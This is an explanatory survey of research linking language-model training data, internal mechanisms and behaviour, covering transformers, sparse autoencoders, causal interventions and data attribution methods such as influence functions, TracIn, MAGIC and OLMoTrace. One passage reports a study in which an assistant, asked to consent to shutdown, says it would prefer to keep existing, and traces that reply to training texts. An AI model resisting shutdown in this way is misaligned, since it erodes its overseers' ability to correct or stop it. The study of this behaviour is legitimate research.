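# How training data shape the internal mechanisms and behaviour of language models

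## What are the three things being linked, and what counts as a link?

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, and it can write by repeatedly choosing a piece according to those probabilities. Developers choose an architecture and a training procedure, then run the procedure on a very large body of text, rather than writing the rules behind the probabilities themselves. Training produces the model's parameters, a long list of numbers that determine how the model responds to any text.

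Research on how training data shape language models links the training texts, the internal mechanisms that the trained parameters implement, and the model's behaviour. A behaviour is a measured property of the outputs, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. Different groups have mostly studied different pairs of these. Some trace a model's answers back to particular documents, some analyse the internal workings of a finished model, and some study how internal structure forms during training.

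### How a model learns from text

Software first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position the model receives the tokens so far and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually follows. A probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. For a text of $T$ tokens, with parameters $\theta$, the average loss is

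$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

Training lowers this number in small steps. For each batch of text, the training program computes the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly. It then moves every parameter a little in the direction that reduces the loss:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}}),$$

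where $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. This is stochastic gradient descent. Developers generally use refinements of it, but the principle is the same: a training text acts on the model by pushing its parameters. The push depends on where the parameters already stand. Once a model predicts a sentence almost perfectly, the loss on that sentence is close to zero and another copy of it has hardly any effect. What a text teaches therefore depends on when it arrives and on what came before it.

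In pretraining, the longest stage, the model predicts the next token across a broad collection of web pages, books and code. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss on a much smaller set of chosen examples, often instructions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, people or an automatic scorer rate them, and the updates make highly rated answers more probable. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) treats both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback as ways of changing the effective distribution of training data. This is a broad use of the word "data", since in reinforcement learning the model generates much of the text itself, but the sampled answers and their scores still affect the parameters through gradient updates, as web pages do in pretraining.

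### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all the models in this literature are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The running vector at each position is called the residual stream. As Barez, Wu and colleagues explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, each layer reads from this stream and adds its results back into it. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the stream after layer $\ell$ is

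$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right),$$

where $h_0$ is the starting vector for the token and the other terms are the outputs of the two kinds of component in each layer.

Attention heads move information between positions. Each head uses learned matrices to compute a query, a key and a value from the vector at every position. How well the current position's query matches an earlier position's key determines how much weight the earlier position gets. The head then adds a weighted mixture of the values to the current position's stream. A multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number (these numbers are the neurons) and multiplies by a second matrix. MLPs perform much of the model's factual recall and much of its processing of information that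 the heads have gathered.

All the intermediate numbers are called activations. They change with every text, whereas the parameters are fixed once training ends. Because the components add their outputs together, a researcher can study what happens when one output is removed. Later components take the earlier outputs as input, though, so their own outputs will change too.

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One hypothesis is that models pack more concepts into a vector than it has dimensions, so concepts have to share neurons. Researchers therefore often look for features instead of studying individual neurons. In the usual linear form, a feature is a direction in activation space that tends to stand for one recognisable property of the text, such as being in French or containing an insult. The projection of an activation onto that direction measures how strongly the feature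 is present.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that searches for such directions automatically. It takes an activation vector $h$ and rewrites it as a sum of directions $f_i$ from a large dictionary, with strengths $z_i$. Its standard training objective is

$$\|h-\hat h\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i |z_i|, \qquad \hat h = \sum_i z_i f_i.$$

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction. The second penalises using many features at once, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Researchers then label a feature by reading the texts on which it is strongest.

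The labels are not fully reliable. SAEs that start from different random numbers can learn different features from the same model, as Biderman, Khan and colleagues point out in *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for studying how training produces behaviour. Researchers therefore need to test whether the model uses a given feature. One common test is steering, in which an experimenter adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations, or removes the direction, and measures how the outputs change. Even a successful test doesn't rule out other directions with the same effect. For example, researchers have found a single direction that turns refusal up or down, but Barez and colleagues caution that this does not make it the only way the model represents refusal.

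### Where mechanisms sit in the chain

A mechanism is a description of the internal computation that produces a behaviour. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), this description must include the component parts, their causal interactions, and the organisation that makes them produce the phenomenon. The paper also notes that one could write a whole language model as a single mathematical function without explaining anything. Researchers with access to the parameters already have that function, but they want a shorter description that still describes the behaviour accurately. A common form is the circuit, a set of connected units (heads, MLP layers or features) that together carry out an identifiable computation.

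People often draw the subject as a chain running from data to parameters to mechanisms to behaviour. The chain is convenient, but it has one link too many if each arrow is supposed to be a physical cause. The causal diagram is

**training data → parameters → behaviour**

with some further arrows. The architecture, the random starting values and the order of the texts also affect the parameters, and the prompt also affects the behaviour. Mechanisms get no box of their own, because a mechanism is what the parameters do, described at some level of detail. To have the parameters change first and the mechanism change afterwards would count one event twice.

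All the effect of the training data passes through the parameters. If $D$ stands for the data, $x$ for the prompt and $Y$ for the output, then

$$P(Y \mid x,\theta,D) = P(Y \mid x,\theta).$$

If two training histories produced identical parameters, the resulting models would behave identically given the same prompt and surrounding software. A document that the model looks up while answering counts here as part of the prompt, even if it was also in the training set.

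Every effect of training on a model's behaviour comes through the model's internals, so saying this about a particular effect is not a finding. A finding identifies which part of the model carried the effect, and so could be false. For example, researchers might claim that most of the effect ran through four particular attention heads, or along one direction, and that little of it ran through anything else.

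Experimenters can only intervene on a mechanism by changing something physical. They overwrite activations or edit parameters, and then argue that the change corresponds to switching off the mechanism they have described. This argument can fail if the change also disturbed other computations.

The levels also don't map one-to-one. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues stress that a training set usually leaves a model underspecified, because many parameter settings reach equally low loss and some of them solve the task in qualitatively different ways. Such models behave alike on familiar texts but can behave differently on unfamiliar ones. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues attribute the difference to internal algorithms and representations, which is their main reason for studying these internals instead of only testing outputs. An algorithm can also stay the same while the components that carry it out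 change. A claim about "the mechanism" therefore needs to be made at a stated level of detail, since it may be true of the algorithm but false of the particular attention heads.

### Correlation, intervention and mediation

Much of the evidence about these links starts as correlation. Razeghi and colleagues (2022), in work that Barez and colleagues review, found that models did better at arithmetic with numbers that were more frequent in their pretraining data. Frequency might be the cause, or it might only be correlated with the cause, for instance if common numbers appear in clearer worked examples. Finding out requires training again with different number frequencies and the rest of the data unchanged.

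The same caution applies inside a model. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that researchers make a causal claim when they say a head "mediates" a behaviour or a feature "controls" a capability, and that accurate prediction alone does not establish a mechanism they can manipulate. Two quantities inside a network can rise and fall together without either affecting the other, because every activation depends on the prompt and on parameters from a single training run.

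The basic interventions test whether a component is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour. To test necessity, researchers remove or neutralise the component's output (ablation) and see whether the behaviour goes away. To test sufficiency, they take its activation from a prompt that produces the behaviour, insert it into a run on a prompt that does not, and see whether the behaviour appears. In *Mechanistic?*, a history of the term, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) identify this concern with causes as the narrow technical meaning of "mechanistic". They add that many researchers now apply the word to any inspection of a model's insides, so a paper with "mechanistic" in its title may contain no causal test.

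A mediator is a variable through which a cause produces some or all of its effect. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on customer-service conversations, and the model begins to flatter its users and a feature associated with praise becomes more active. The feature mediates the effect if the new data raised its activity and that increase produced at least part of the flattery. A researcher can test this by running the fine-tuned model with the feature held at its old level. If the flattery falls by half, about half of the effect depended on the change in the feature, at least under this intervention, and a formal mediation calculation gives the exact share. If the flattery doesn't change, the feature was probably a by-product, however closely the two had risen together.

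Claims about data can also be ambiguous about what is held fixed. One question is what a document contributes on average across many runs, each started from scratch with the data reshuffled. Another is what it contributed to one particular model from a single run. The answers can differ because texts that arrive late in training tend to have more influence on the final model. Biderman and colleagues complain that researchers often confuse the two questions.

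### A repeated phrase, followed through each link

Suppose a story introduces a character called Ottoline Varga. Three hundred words later the name "Ottoline" appears again, and the model gives a high probability to "Varga". This behaviour is easy to measure as the drop in loss on the surname between its first appearance and its second. The test uses an invented name so that the model can't recall the surname from its training data. After "Marie" in an article on radioactivity, a model can supply "Curie" from memory. The output would look the same, but it would come from a different mechanism with a different origin in the data.

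To test the link between data and behaviour, a researcher could train two models that differ only in their training texts, one on ordinary documents and the other on documents with repeated phrases removed by an editing program. If only the first model learns to continue invented names, repetition in the data caused the difference. The experiment does not show what the model does with the first "Varga" when it predicts the second.

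Linking mechanism to behaviour requires only the first of these models. The usual explanation involves induction heads, attention heads that work with earlier heads to find the previous occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. If the explanation is right, disabling those heads should raise the loss on the second "Varga" and change the loss on "Curie" very little. The explanation would still be incomplete, since Saphra and Wiegreffe note that the strictest definition of a mechanistic explanation also requires showing how the model detects that a pattern is repeating and how it gets from the attended token to its final prediction.

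To connect data and mechanism, the researcher saves checkpoints, or copies of the parameters, at different points in training and looks for the heads in each one. The heads should appear in the run with ordinary text and be absent, or much weaker, in the run without repetition. Finding them at similar strength in both runs would count against the theory, because repetition would then have changed the behaviour in some other way.

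To join the links, the researcher disables the heads in both models and compares the models again. If the gap between them closes, the repeated phrases had their effect through the heads. If half the gap remains, repetition also shaped some other part of the first model that nobody has described yet.

### How a model works, and how it came to work that way

Disabling heads in a finished model explains how it works now, while comparing training runs explains how it came to work that way. In *Interpretability Creationism*, a 2023 essay in the online magazine The Gradient, the researcher Naomi Saphra argued that the field had relied too much on the first kind of explanation. The title refers to methods that look only at a model's final state and ignore how it developed. Saphra recounts that before Darwin, Europeans thought a bird that fed a cuckoo chick was being a gracious host. Without the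 evolutionary history, it was hard to see that the bird had been tricked.

Saphra suspects that interpretability has many stories of this sort. A structure in a trained network may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, and have been useful only early in training, or it may be a side effect that never did anything. In one of the essay's examples, words that are close together in a sentence's grammatical structure often have similar internal representations. This could mean that the model represents grammar, or just that grammatical neighbours such as "football" and "match" often occur together. Evidence from training helps to decide between these explanations, because models learn local patterns early and then learn long-distance dependencies more easily when they can build them from short, familiar phrases.

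In another case, from Saphra's own research, repeated fine-tuning runs produced text classifiers that fell into distinct clusters, and the members of a cluster generalised in similar ways. The runs might have become trapped in different regions of the loss surface, or one cluster might have consisted of slower runs that would eventually join the other. Saphra and colleagues examined several checkpoints and found that models near the centre of a cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on, while some others moved to the better cluster.

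A model's training history helps researchers choose between partial descriptions of the finished model, several of which may fit it. If the parameters carry all the effect of the data, a complete account of the final parameters would predict everything the model does, and the history would add nothing, but nobody has such an account. Researchers also need to study the history when they want to train the next model differently. Biderman and colleagues make this second point. They contrast asking why a model gave a certain output with asking why it developed the behaviour at all, and argue that an account of the training process can apply to every model the process yields.

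Saphra still uses the evolutionary comparison. Quanta Magazine (2025) quotes Saphra's version of a geneticist's well-known remark: "Nothing makes sense in AI except in the light of stochastic gradient descent." This is a stronger claim than the essay in The Gradient makes, since the essay accepts that static analysis can support simple claims, such as that a neuron responds to a certain property. The essay also says that researchers who watch a model develop still need interventions to support causal claims.

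Biologists have long separated these kinds of explanation. In 1963 the biologist Niko Tinbergen proposed four questions about any animal behaviour: what mechanism produces it, how it develops in the individual, how it evolved, and what function it serves. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) adapts them to AI, following earlier work by Rahwan and colleagues. Mechanism is the internal cause of a machine's behaviour. Development covers the training data, architecture and other engineering through which the machine acquires that behaviour. Evolution covers the incentives that shaped the dominant kinds of model, and function is the behaviour's purpose or consequence.

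In this scheme, training is development, like a bird learning its song, whereas Saphra compares it to the evolution of the species. Neither comparison is exact. Training changes a single network step by step, as growing up changes an animal, but the network starts from random numbers with almost no inherited behaviour, so training must also do much of what evolution does for animals. The questions of mechanism and development matter most for studying training data, and each needs its own answer.

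### Research programmes and open models

Training data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to some property of the finished model. Its methods include influence functions, which approximate the effect of giving one example slightly more weight, without retraining the model. Other researchers retrain the model with some data removed, added or replaced. Mechanistic interpretability studies finished models. Developmental interpretability studies how internal structure forms during training. Barez and colleagues distinguish it from a related programme, "interpretability across time", which mainly aims to forecast behaviour and to intervene before training ends.

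| Link | Who studies it | Typical intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Data and behaviour | Training data attribution; data-intervention experiments | Retrain with some texts removed, added or replaced |
| Mechanism and behaviour | Mechanistic interpretability | Ablate, replace or steer activations in a finished model |
| Data and mechanism | Developmental interpretability | Restart from a checkpoint with one factor changed, then compare internals |
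| Data, mechanism and behaviour together | Joint studies | Change the data, then block or restore the suspected mechanism |

What outsiders can study depends on what a developer releases. Through a chat window, they can measure little beyond behaviour. With published parameters, they can also study the link from mechanism to behaviour. OpenAI has published the parameters of its gpt-oss models but has not fully disclosed how it trained them. Barez and colleagues report that these models resist harmful fine-tuning much better than comparable open models. Outsiders can examine this resistance but cannot work out which part of training produced it.

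The other links require the training texts and a record of the training run. Pythia, a family of models from the research group EleutherAI, comes with intermediate checkpoints and was trained on a public corpus called the Pile. The Allen Institute for AI also publishes the data and checkpoints for its OLMo models. With these, a researcher can search for the training documents that led to an answer, find when a circuit appeared, or go back to a checkpoint and continue training on different text. Research groups can also test each other's explanations on the same run.

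Results from a single training run can still mislead, because they may partly reflect the run's random starting values and data order. Van der Wal and colleagues (2025) compared training runs with different random seeds. According to Barez and colleagues, the study found that capabilities generally emerged at similar stages and representations developed consistently, although some runs differed substantially from the rest. A mechanism found in one public model is therefore reasonable evidence about models trained the same way with different seeds, but attributing the mechanism to the data requires examining more than one run.

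## How can a behaviour be traced to training examples?

When a model gives a surprising answer, its developer may want to know which training documents are responsible. Training data attribution turns this into a question about a training run that never happened: how likely would the answer have been if a certain document had been missing? Answering it requires no knowledge of heads or features. The developer needs only a number $f(\theta)$ that measures the behaviour, usually the log-probability of the answer given the prompt. (Some recent methods instead score documents by their effect on an attention head or on a concept inside the model.)

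The direct method, leave-one-out retraining, is to delete the document, train again from the start, and measure how much $f$ changes. Scoring a million documents this way would take a million extra runs, so most methods estimate the change without retraining. Researchers can check these estimates on a small model by deleting some documents and retraining it.

### Giving one document slightly more weight

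The influence function came out of robust statistics in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017. Grosse, Bae and colleagues applied it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). The method changes a document's weight in the training objective by a tiny amount instead of deleting the document.

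Let the training loss be an average over $N$ documents, $J(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i L(z_i,\theta)$, and suppose that training finds the parameters $\theta^*$ that minimise it. If document $z_m$ gets extra weight $\epsilon$, the best parameters become

$$\theta^*(\epsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\; J(\theta)+\epsilon L(z_m,\theta).$$

The gradient is zero at a minimum, so for every small $\epsilon$

$$\nabla J(\theta^*(\epsilon))+\epsilon\,\nabla L(z_m,\theta^*(\epsilon))=0.$$

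Now differentiate with respect to $\epsilon$ and set $\epsilon=0$. The first term becomes $H\,d\theta^*/d\epsilon$, where the Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $J$, and the second becomes $\nabla L(z_m,\theta^*)$. Solving for the change in the parameters, and using the chain rule to get from the parameters to the behaviour, gives

$$\frac{d\theta^*}{d\epsilon}=-H^{-1}\nabla L(z_m,\theta^*),\qquad \mathcal I_f(z_m)=-\nabla f(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\nabla L(z_m,\theta^*).$$

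The vector $-\nabla L$ points in the direction that reduces the document's loss fastest. Multiplying it by the inverse Hessian gives the predicted change in the parameters. For a given gradient, this change is larger in directions where the loss curves less, because the other documents constrain the parameters less there. The gradient $\nabla f$ measures how much the change affects the behaviour. Deleting a document reduces its weight in the average from $1/N$ to zero, so setting $\epsilon=-1/N$ gives the predicted effect of deletion.

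A model with a single parameter shows what this estimate leaves out. The model predicts the numbers 1, 2 and 6 with one value $\theta$, and its loss on each number $x$ is $\frac12(\theta-x)^2$. Training sets $\theta$ to the mean, 3. The Hessian is 1, and the gradient of the loss on the 6 is $3-6=-3$, so $d\theta^*/d\epsilon=3$. Removing the 6 means $\epsilon=-\frac13$, so the estimated change is $-1$ and the predicted parameter is 2. Retraining on 1 and 2 alone gives 1.5.

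In this case one can write down the whole curve that the influence function approximates:

$$\theta^*(\epsilon)=\frac{3+6\epsilon}{1+\epsilon}=3+3\epsilon-3\epsilon^2+3\epsilon^3-\dots$$

A first-order estimate keeps the $3\epsilon$ term and drops everything after it. At $\epsilon=-\frac13$ the dropped terms are $-\frac13$, $-\frac19$, $-\frac1{27}$ and so on, which add up to the missing $-\frac12$. The 6 pulled the parameter upwards and also supplied a third of the curvature that held the parameter in place. Without the 6, the curvature falls to $\frac23$, so the remaining numbers pull the parameter further than the estimate predicts.

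With $N$ numbers instead of three, the estimate is $(N-1)/N$ of the true change, or 99.9% of it for a thousand numbers. A language model is trained on far more documents than that, so this error should matter little when only one is removed, but larger errors come from the Hessian.

### A matrix too large to invert

The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter. For a model with a billion parameters, that makes $10^{18}$ entries, too many to store, let alone invert. Earlier researchers used iterative solvers that avoid constructing the full matrix, but Grosse and colleagues note that these can take thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient.

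The derivation also assumed that training ends at a unique minimum. Developers normally stop before reaching a minimum, and a large network has many equally good minima. The Hessian can then have zero eigenvalues and so no inverse, or negative eigenvalues, in which case the formula describes movement around a point that isn't a minimum.

The usual repair replaces $H$ with the Gauss-Newton matrix plus a small damping term:

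$$G+\lambda I,\qquad G=\frac1N\sum_i J_i^\top H_i J_i.$$

Here $J_i$ describes how the model's outputs on example $i$ change with the parameters, and $H_i$ is the curvature of the loss with respect to those outputs. Using $G$ amounts to approximating the outputs as a linear function of the parameters near their current values. The eigenvalues of $G$ are never negative, so adding a positive $\lambda$ to each of them makes the matrix invertible.

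Using $G+\lambda I$ changes what the score approximates, from the effect of retraining from scratch without the document to what Bae and colleagues (2022) call the proximal Bregman response. This response is how the model changes when its finished parameters are adjusted to fit the document a little better or worse, with penalties for changing predictions on the rest of the training set and for moving far from the finished parameters. Grosse and colleagues therefore expect influence functions to miss large nonlinear events in training, such as the formation of complex circuits.

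$G$ is as large as $H$, so it must be approximated too. EK-FAC, short for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, first ignores interactions between layers, which leaves one block per layer. Within a layer, the gradient of the weights is a product of two vectors, the activations coming in and the gradient flowing back from the output. EK-FAC treats these as statistically independent, so it can approximate the block with two small matrices, one holding the covariances of the activations and the other those of the backward gradients. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, the block has 16 trillion entries, while the two small matrices have 17 million between them and can be inverted separately.

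The independence assumption distorts the result. EK-FAC partly corrects this by keeping the directions that the small matrices define and remeasuring how much the gradients vary along each one. Grosse and colleagues found it about as accurate as the older iterative solver and orders of magnitude faster. However, they measured accuracy against the proximal response and did not establish how well that response matches real training.

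The program can compute $(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla f$ once for each query, but it must then compare the result with the gradient of every candidate document, and computing those gradients for a whole corpus takes about as much computation as pretraining. Grosse and colleagues tried two ways to reduce this work. One was to keep only the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the query, which biases the search towards matching vocabulary and misses documents related only in meaning. The other was to compress the query gradients so that hundreds fitted in memory, and score each document against all of them in one pass. Even then, they searched only a fraction of the corpus. They also counted influence only through the MLP parameters, holding the attention layers fixed.

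### What the influential documents looked like

In the best-known query from the 2023 work, a user asks an AI assistant to consent to being shut down, and the assistant replies that it would prefer to continue existing and learning. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential training sequences shared short strings such as "continue existing" with the reply but were otherwise largely unrelated to it, including one about bishops in colonial America. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential sequence was a science fiction passage in which the computer Hal pleads with its crew to stay, and the next described a man close to death in a desert.

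Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), the company's summary of the work, describes the same shift for a word problem. The smaller model's most influential training sequence merely shared the word "clip" with the question, while the larger model's explained the reasoning for a similar problem. The researchers also translated the shutdown exchange into Korean and Turkish and measured how strongly the ten most influential English sequences affected the translated versions. This influence across languages grew considerably with model size.

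Influence roughly followed a power law, with a small share of sequences accounting for most of it. No single sequence had enough influence to account for a typical sentence, which is evidence against the models reciting a handful of documents. Surprisingly, though, the order of phrases limited the abstraction. A training sequence had significant influence only when phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the completion. Reversing the order reduced the influence almost to zero.

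Grosse and colleagues conclude that role-playing behaviour such as the shutdown reply comes from imitating similar behaviour in the training texts rather than from sophisticated planning. The rankings fit this conclusion, but they are weaker evidence for it than they seem, because the influence calculations used pretrained models, while the assistant that wrote the reply had also been fine-tuned. The calculations therefore could not measure any contribution from the fine-tuning examples.

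In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis and colleagues (2024) examined whether models recite answers from their training data. They ranked documents from 2.5 billion tokens of pretraining data by their influence on how two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, answered factual questions and three kinds of simple mathematical problem. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer and were mostly different for each question. For the mathematical problems, the most influential documents usually contained neither the answer nor the intermediate results. A document that influenced one problem tended to have a similar influence on other problems of the same kind. Many of these documents demonstrated a method in formulas or code, which the researchers call procedural knowledge.

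### Following the training run

Influence functions look only at the end of training. TracIn, from 2020, adds up what happened along the way. If one update uses document $z_m$ with learning rate $\eta_t$, the loss on a test text changes by approximately

$$-\eta_t\,\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\theta_t)^\top\nabla L(z_m,\theta_t).$$

When the loss gradients for a training document and a test text point in similar directions, learning the document also helps the model predict the test text. TracIn sums the dot products of these gradients over saved checkpoints, so helpful documents score high. It requires no matrix inversion, but it does not account for how an early change to the parameters alters every later update.

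Datamodels, which Ilyas and colleagues introduced in 2022, rely on actual retraining. Researchers train many models on random subsets of the data and fit a linear regression that predicts $f$ from which documents each subset contained. Each document's coefficient is its estimated influence. Training so many models takes a lot of computation, so TRAK (2023) estimates the result with less. According to Barez and colleagues, TRAK approximates the trained network as a linear model, compresses the gradients by random projection, and averages the scores over a few trained models.

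Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, went back to the influence function and calculated it exactly. They give every document a weight $w_i$, normally 1, and treat the entire training run as one long function from the weights to the final behaviour. An algorithm called REPLAY then differentiates this function. It starts from the finished model and moves backwards through the updates, working out at each one how the documents in that batch affected the final result and how the result depended on the state before the update. The predicted effect of removing a set $S$ is

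$$\Delta f(S)\approx-\sum_{i\in S}\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}.$$

Computing these derivatives does not require assuming that training has converged, or inverting a Hessian. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, had already used such derivatives on models with up to two billion parameters.

The training procedure has to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the weights must produce only a small change in the derivative. Many standard procedures are not smooth. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but then the documents used in those steps get no score.

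### Do the scores predict retraining?

The common test of an attribution method is the linear datamodeling score. Researchers remove a random fraction of the training data, retrain, and record $f$. They repeat this for many random subsets and calculate the rank correlation between the recorded values and the method's predictions. A score of 1 means the method ranked all the retrained models correctly by $f$.

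Ilyas and Engstrom ran this test on a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text and on the two-billion-parameter Gemma-2B fine-tuned on instructions. They fine-tuned Gemma with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. When they removed a random 1% of Gemma's fine-tuning data, MAGIC scored 0.97, while EK-FAC and TRAK did no better than guessing.

MAGIC's scores fell as the share of training data removed rose towards 20%, because MAGIC eliminates errors in the slope but not the error from using a slope to predict the effect of removal. In the one-parameter model, the exact slope is still 3, so even an exact influence function would predict 2 when the answer is 1.5.

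The 0.97 also depends on what counts as retraining, since runs on identical data can differ in their starting values and data order. For a method with prediction $\hat f(w)$, the expected squared error over such runs splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb E\big[(\hat f(w)-f(w))^2\big]=\big(\hat f(w)-\mathbb E[f(w)]\big)^2+\operatorname{Var}[f(w)].$$

Attribution methods cannot reduce the variance, because the choice of data does not cause it. Ilyas and Engstrom remove it by fixing the starting values and the order of the batches, so each retraining repeats the original run with some documents missing. The score therefore applies to only one model, and a developer who wanted a document's average effect would have to repeat the calculation over several seeds. The comparison also somewhat disadvantages the older methods, since EK-FAC approximates a local adjustment of the finished model and TRAK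 averages over models by design.

Attributing a single query with MAGIC takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, and each further query takes the same amount again. EK-FAC and TRAK need a lot of compute up front but little more for each further query. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce the compute MAGIC needs. Because differentiation is linear, a backward pass through training can handle a weighted combination of queries as easily as a single one. They therefore run a few well-chosen combinations, each with an additional forward pass, and use the results to estimate the influence on each query. The estimates miss any part of a query's influence that the combinations don't cover. On a 92-million-parameter language model trained on children's stories, this method beat the other available ways of using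 the same number of passes.

Methods that follow the training run with less computation have often assumed plain gradient descent, but developers nearly always use AdamW, an optimiser that keeps running averages of past gradients and rescales the step for each parameter. Removing a document therefore also changes later steps through those averages. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) derived a version that accounts for this effect and compared both versions with retraining. They left an example out of a single update, replayed the rest of the run, and measured how well each version's scores ranked the resulting changes.

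| Model and training text | Learning rate | Correlation, assuming gradient descent | Correlation, modelling AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 on WikiText-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 on WikiText-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B on Alpaca | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B on Alpaca | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Even the corrected scores were poor for Llama at the highest learning rate. Each update adds a small first-order error, which is larger for larger steps, and these errors accumulate until training ends. In small image classifiers, Deng and colleagues found that scores were less accurate for examples from earlier in the run. If language models behave similarly, documents from the start of pretraining will be the hardest to score. Pretraining is also far longer than any of these fine-tuning runs, so errors have more updates over which to accumulate.

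### Removing many documents at once

Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) warn in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that the effect of removing a group of documents is not the sum of the documents' scores. This matters because developers usually want to delete everything that causes a bad behaviour, and the obvious procedure is to remove the documents with the highest scores. They also distinguish removing documents from slightly reweighting them and from replacing one mixture of data with another, since an accurate estimate for one of these actions may be wrong for the others.

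The effect of removing a group of examples can differ from the sum of their individual effects. If a model's only parameter is the mean of 1, 2 and 6, removing only the 2 raises it from 3 to 3.5, and removing only the 6 lowers it to 1.5. These changes add up to $-1$, which would put the parameter at 2, but removing both numbers leaves it at 1. Approximation error doesn't explain the difference, because both individual effects are exact. In language models, this typically happens when training data repeat information. If two documents state the same fact, the model may still learn it if either one is removed, but not if both are. Leave-one-out scores would then be near zero for both documents.

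Matlin and colleagues discuss a pretraining experiment by Coalson and colleagues (2025) in which deleting documents by score worked badly. Coalson's group trained Pythia-160M on a billion tokens of web text and used EK-FAC to rank the documents by their estimated influence on the model's toxic outputs. Removing the top-ranked 10% of documents reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Removing half the documents reduced it by 33%, but perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, worsened by 21%.

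Scoring whole documents was part of the problem, because a high score could come from toxic passages, from common function words shared with the queries, or from odd isolated tokens in harmless text. The researchers then subtracted the gradients of non-toxic queries and selected dense clusters of high-scoring tokens, which made up only about 2% of the tokens. They penalised the model for learning these tokens during pretraining. In models with up to a billion parameters, toxicity on held-out prompts fell by a factor of four to ten, and fluency stayed within the normal range.

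Deleting the top-ranked documents is a more demanding test than the linear datamodeling score, which uses random deletions. A random 1% of the data includes some documents that strengthen the behaviour and others that weaken it, so many of the errors in their estimated influence can cancel. The top-ranked documents all affect the behaviour in the same direction, so errors are less likely to cancel. A method could therefore score well on random deletions and still mislead a developer who deletes from the top of the list.

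### Documents that match the output

A simpler approach is to search the training data for text that matches the model's output, as OLMoTrace does for the OLMo models. It uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus sorted alphabetically by the text that follows, which lets a program look up any phrase like a word in a dictionary. Starting at each word in the output, OLMoTrace finds the longest run of tokens that appears verbatim in the corpus, then discards any match contained in a longer one. It can search trillions of tokens from both pretraining and later training stages.

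A match proves that the text was in the training data, but not that the model would have written anything different without it. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a short biography of Celine Dion produces matches that include the phrase "performing at a young age and gained", which could appear in a biography of almost any singer. They therefore class OLMoTrace as a retrieval tool for text that the model may have memorised. The tool also misses the influence of training examples that share no exact wording with the output. When Barez and colleagues applied influence functions to a Chinese translation of a paragraph about a dog and a frisbee, the highest-ranked training examples included English and Chinese sentences about a pop singer's career, which shared the prompt's task but not its topic.

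Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, tested whether gradients are better than word overlap at telling training examples that cause a behaviour from ones that only look relevant. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, such as the value a made-up function always returns. Only the documents they wrote could have taught the model these facts, so they knew in advance which documents were responsible. They varied the number of documents for each fact and added distractors that imitated the test question's format but described an unrelated function.

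TRAK recovered about 90% of the right documents when there was one per fact, but less than 10% when there were fifty. EK-FAC's recall fell from 70% to 45% over the same change. Distractors reduced TRAK's recall almost to zero. BM25, a decades-old search formula that ranks documents by the distinctive words they share with a query, did well throughout. Its task was easy because each invented function had a unique name, but the gradient methods did not benefit from the same names.

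Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to the loss function. If the model gives probability $p$ to the correct token, the gradient of the usual loss contains a factor of $1-p$. At $p=0.99$, this factor makes the gradient 100 times smaller. The finished model often predicts the words it learned the fact from most confidently, so those words contribute almost nothing to the score, and averaging over the document's other tokens hides what they do contribute. A gradient taken at the end of training can therefore fail to reflect what the model learned from the first copy of a document.

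Two changes raised the recall of a plain gradient comparison from 1% to 100% in one setting with distractors and fifty documents per fact. The first was to replace the loss with the negative log-odds, $-\log[p/(1-p)]$, whose gradient does not vanish as $p$ approaches 1. The second was to count only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document.

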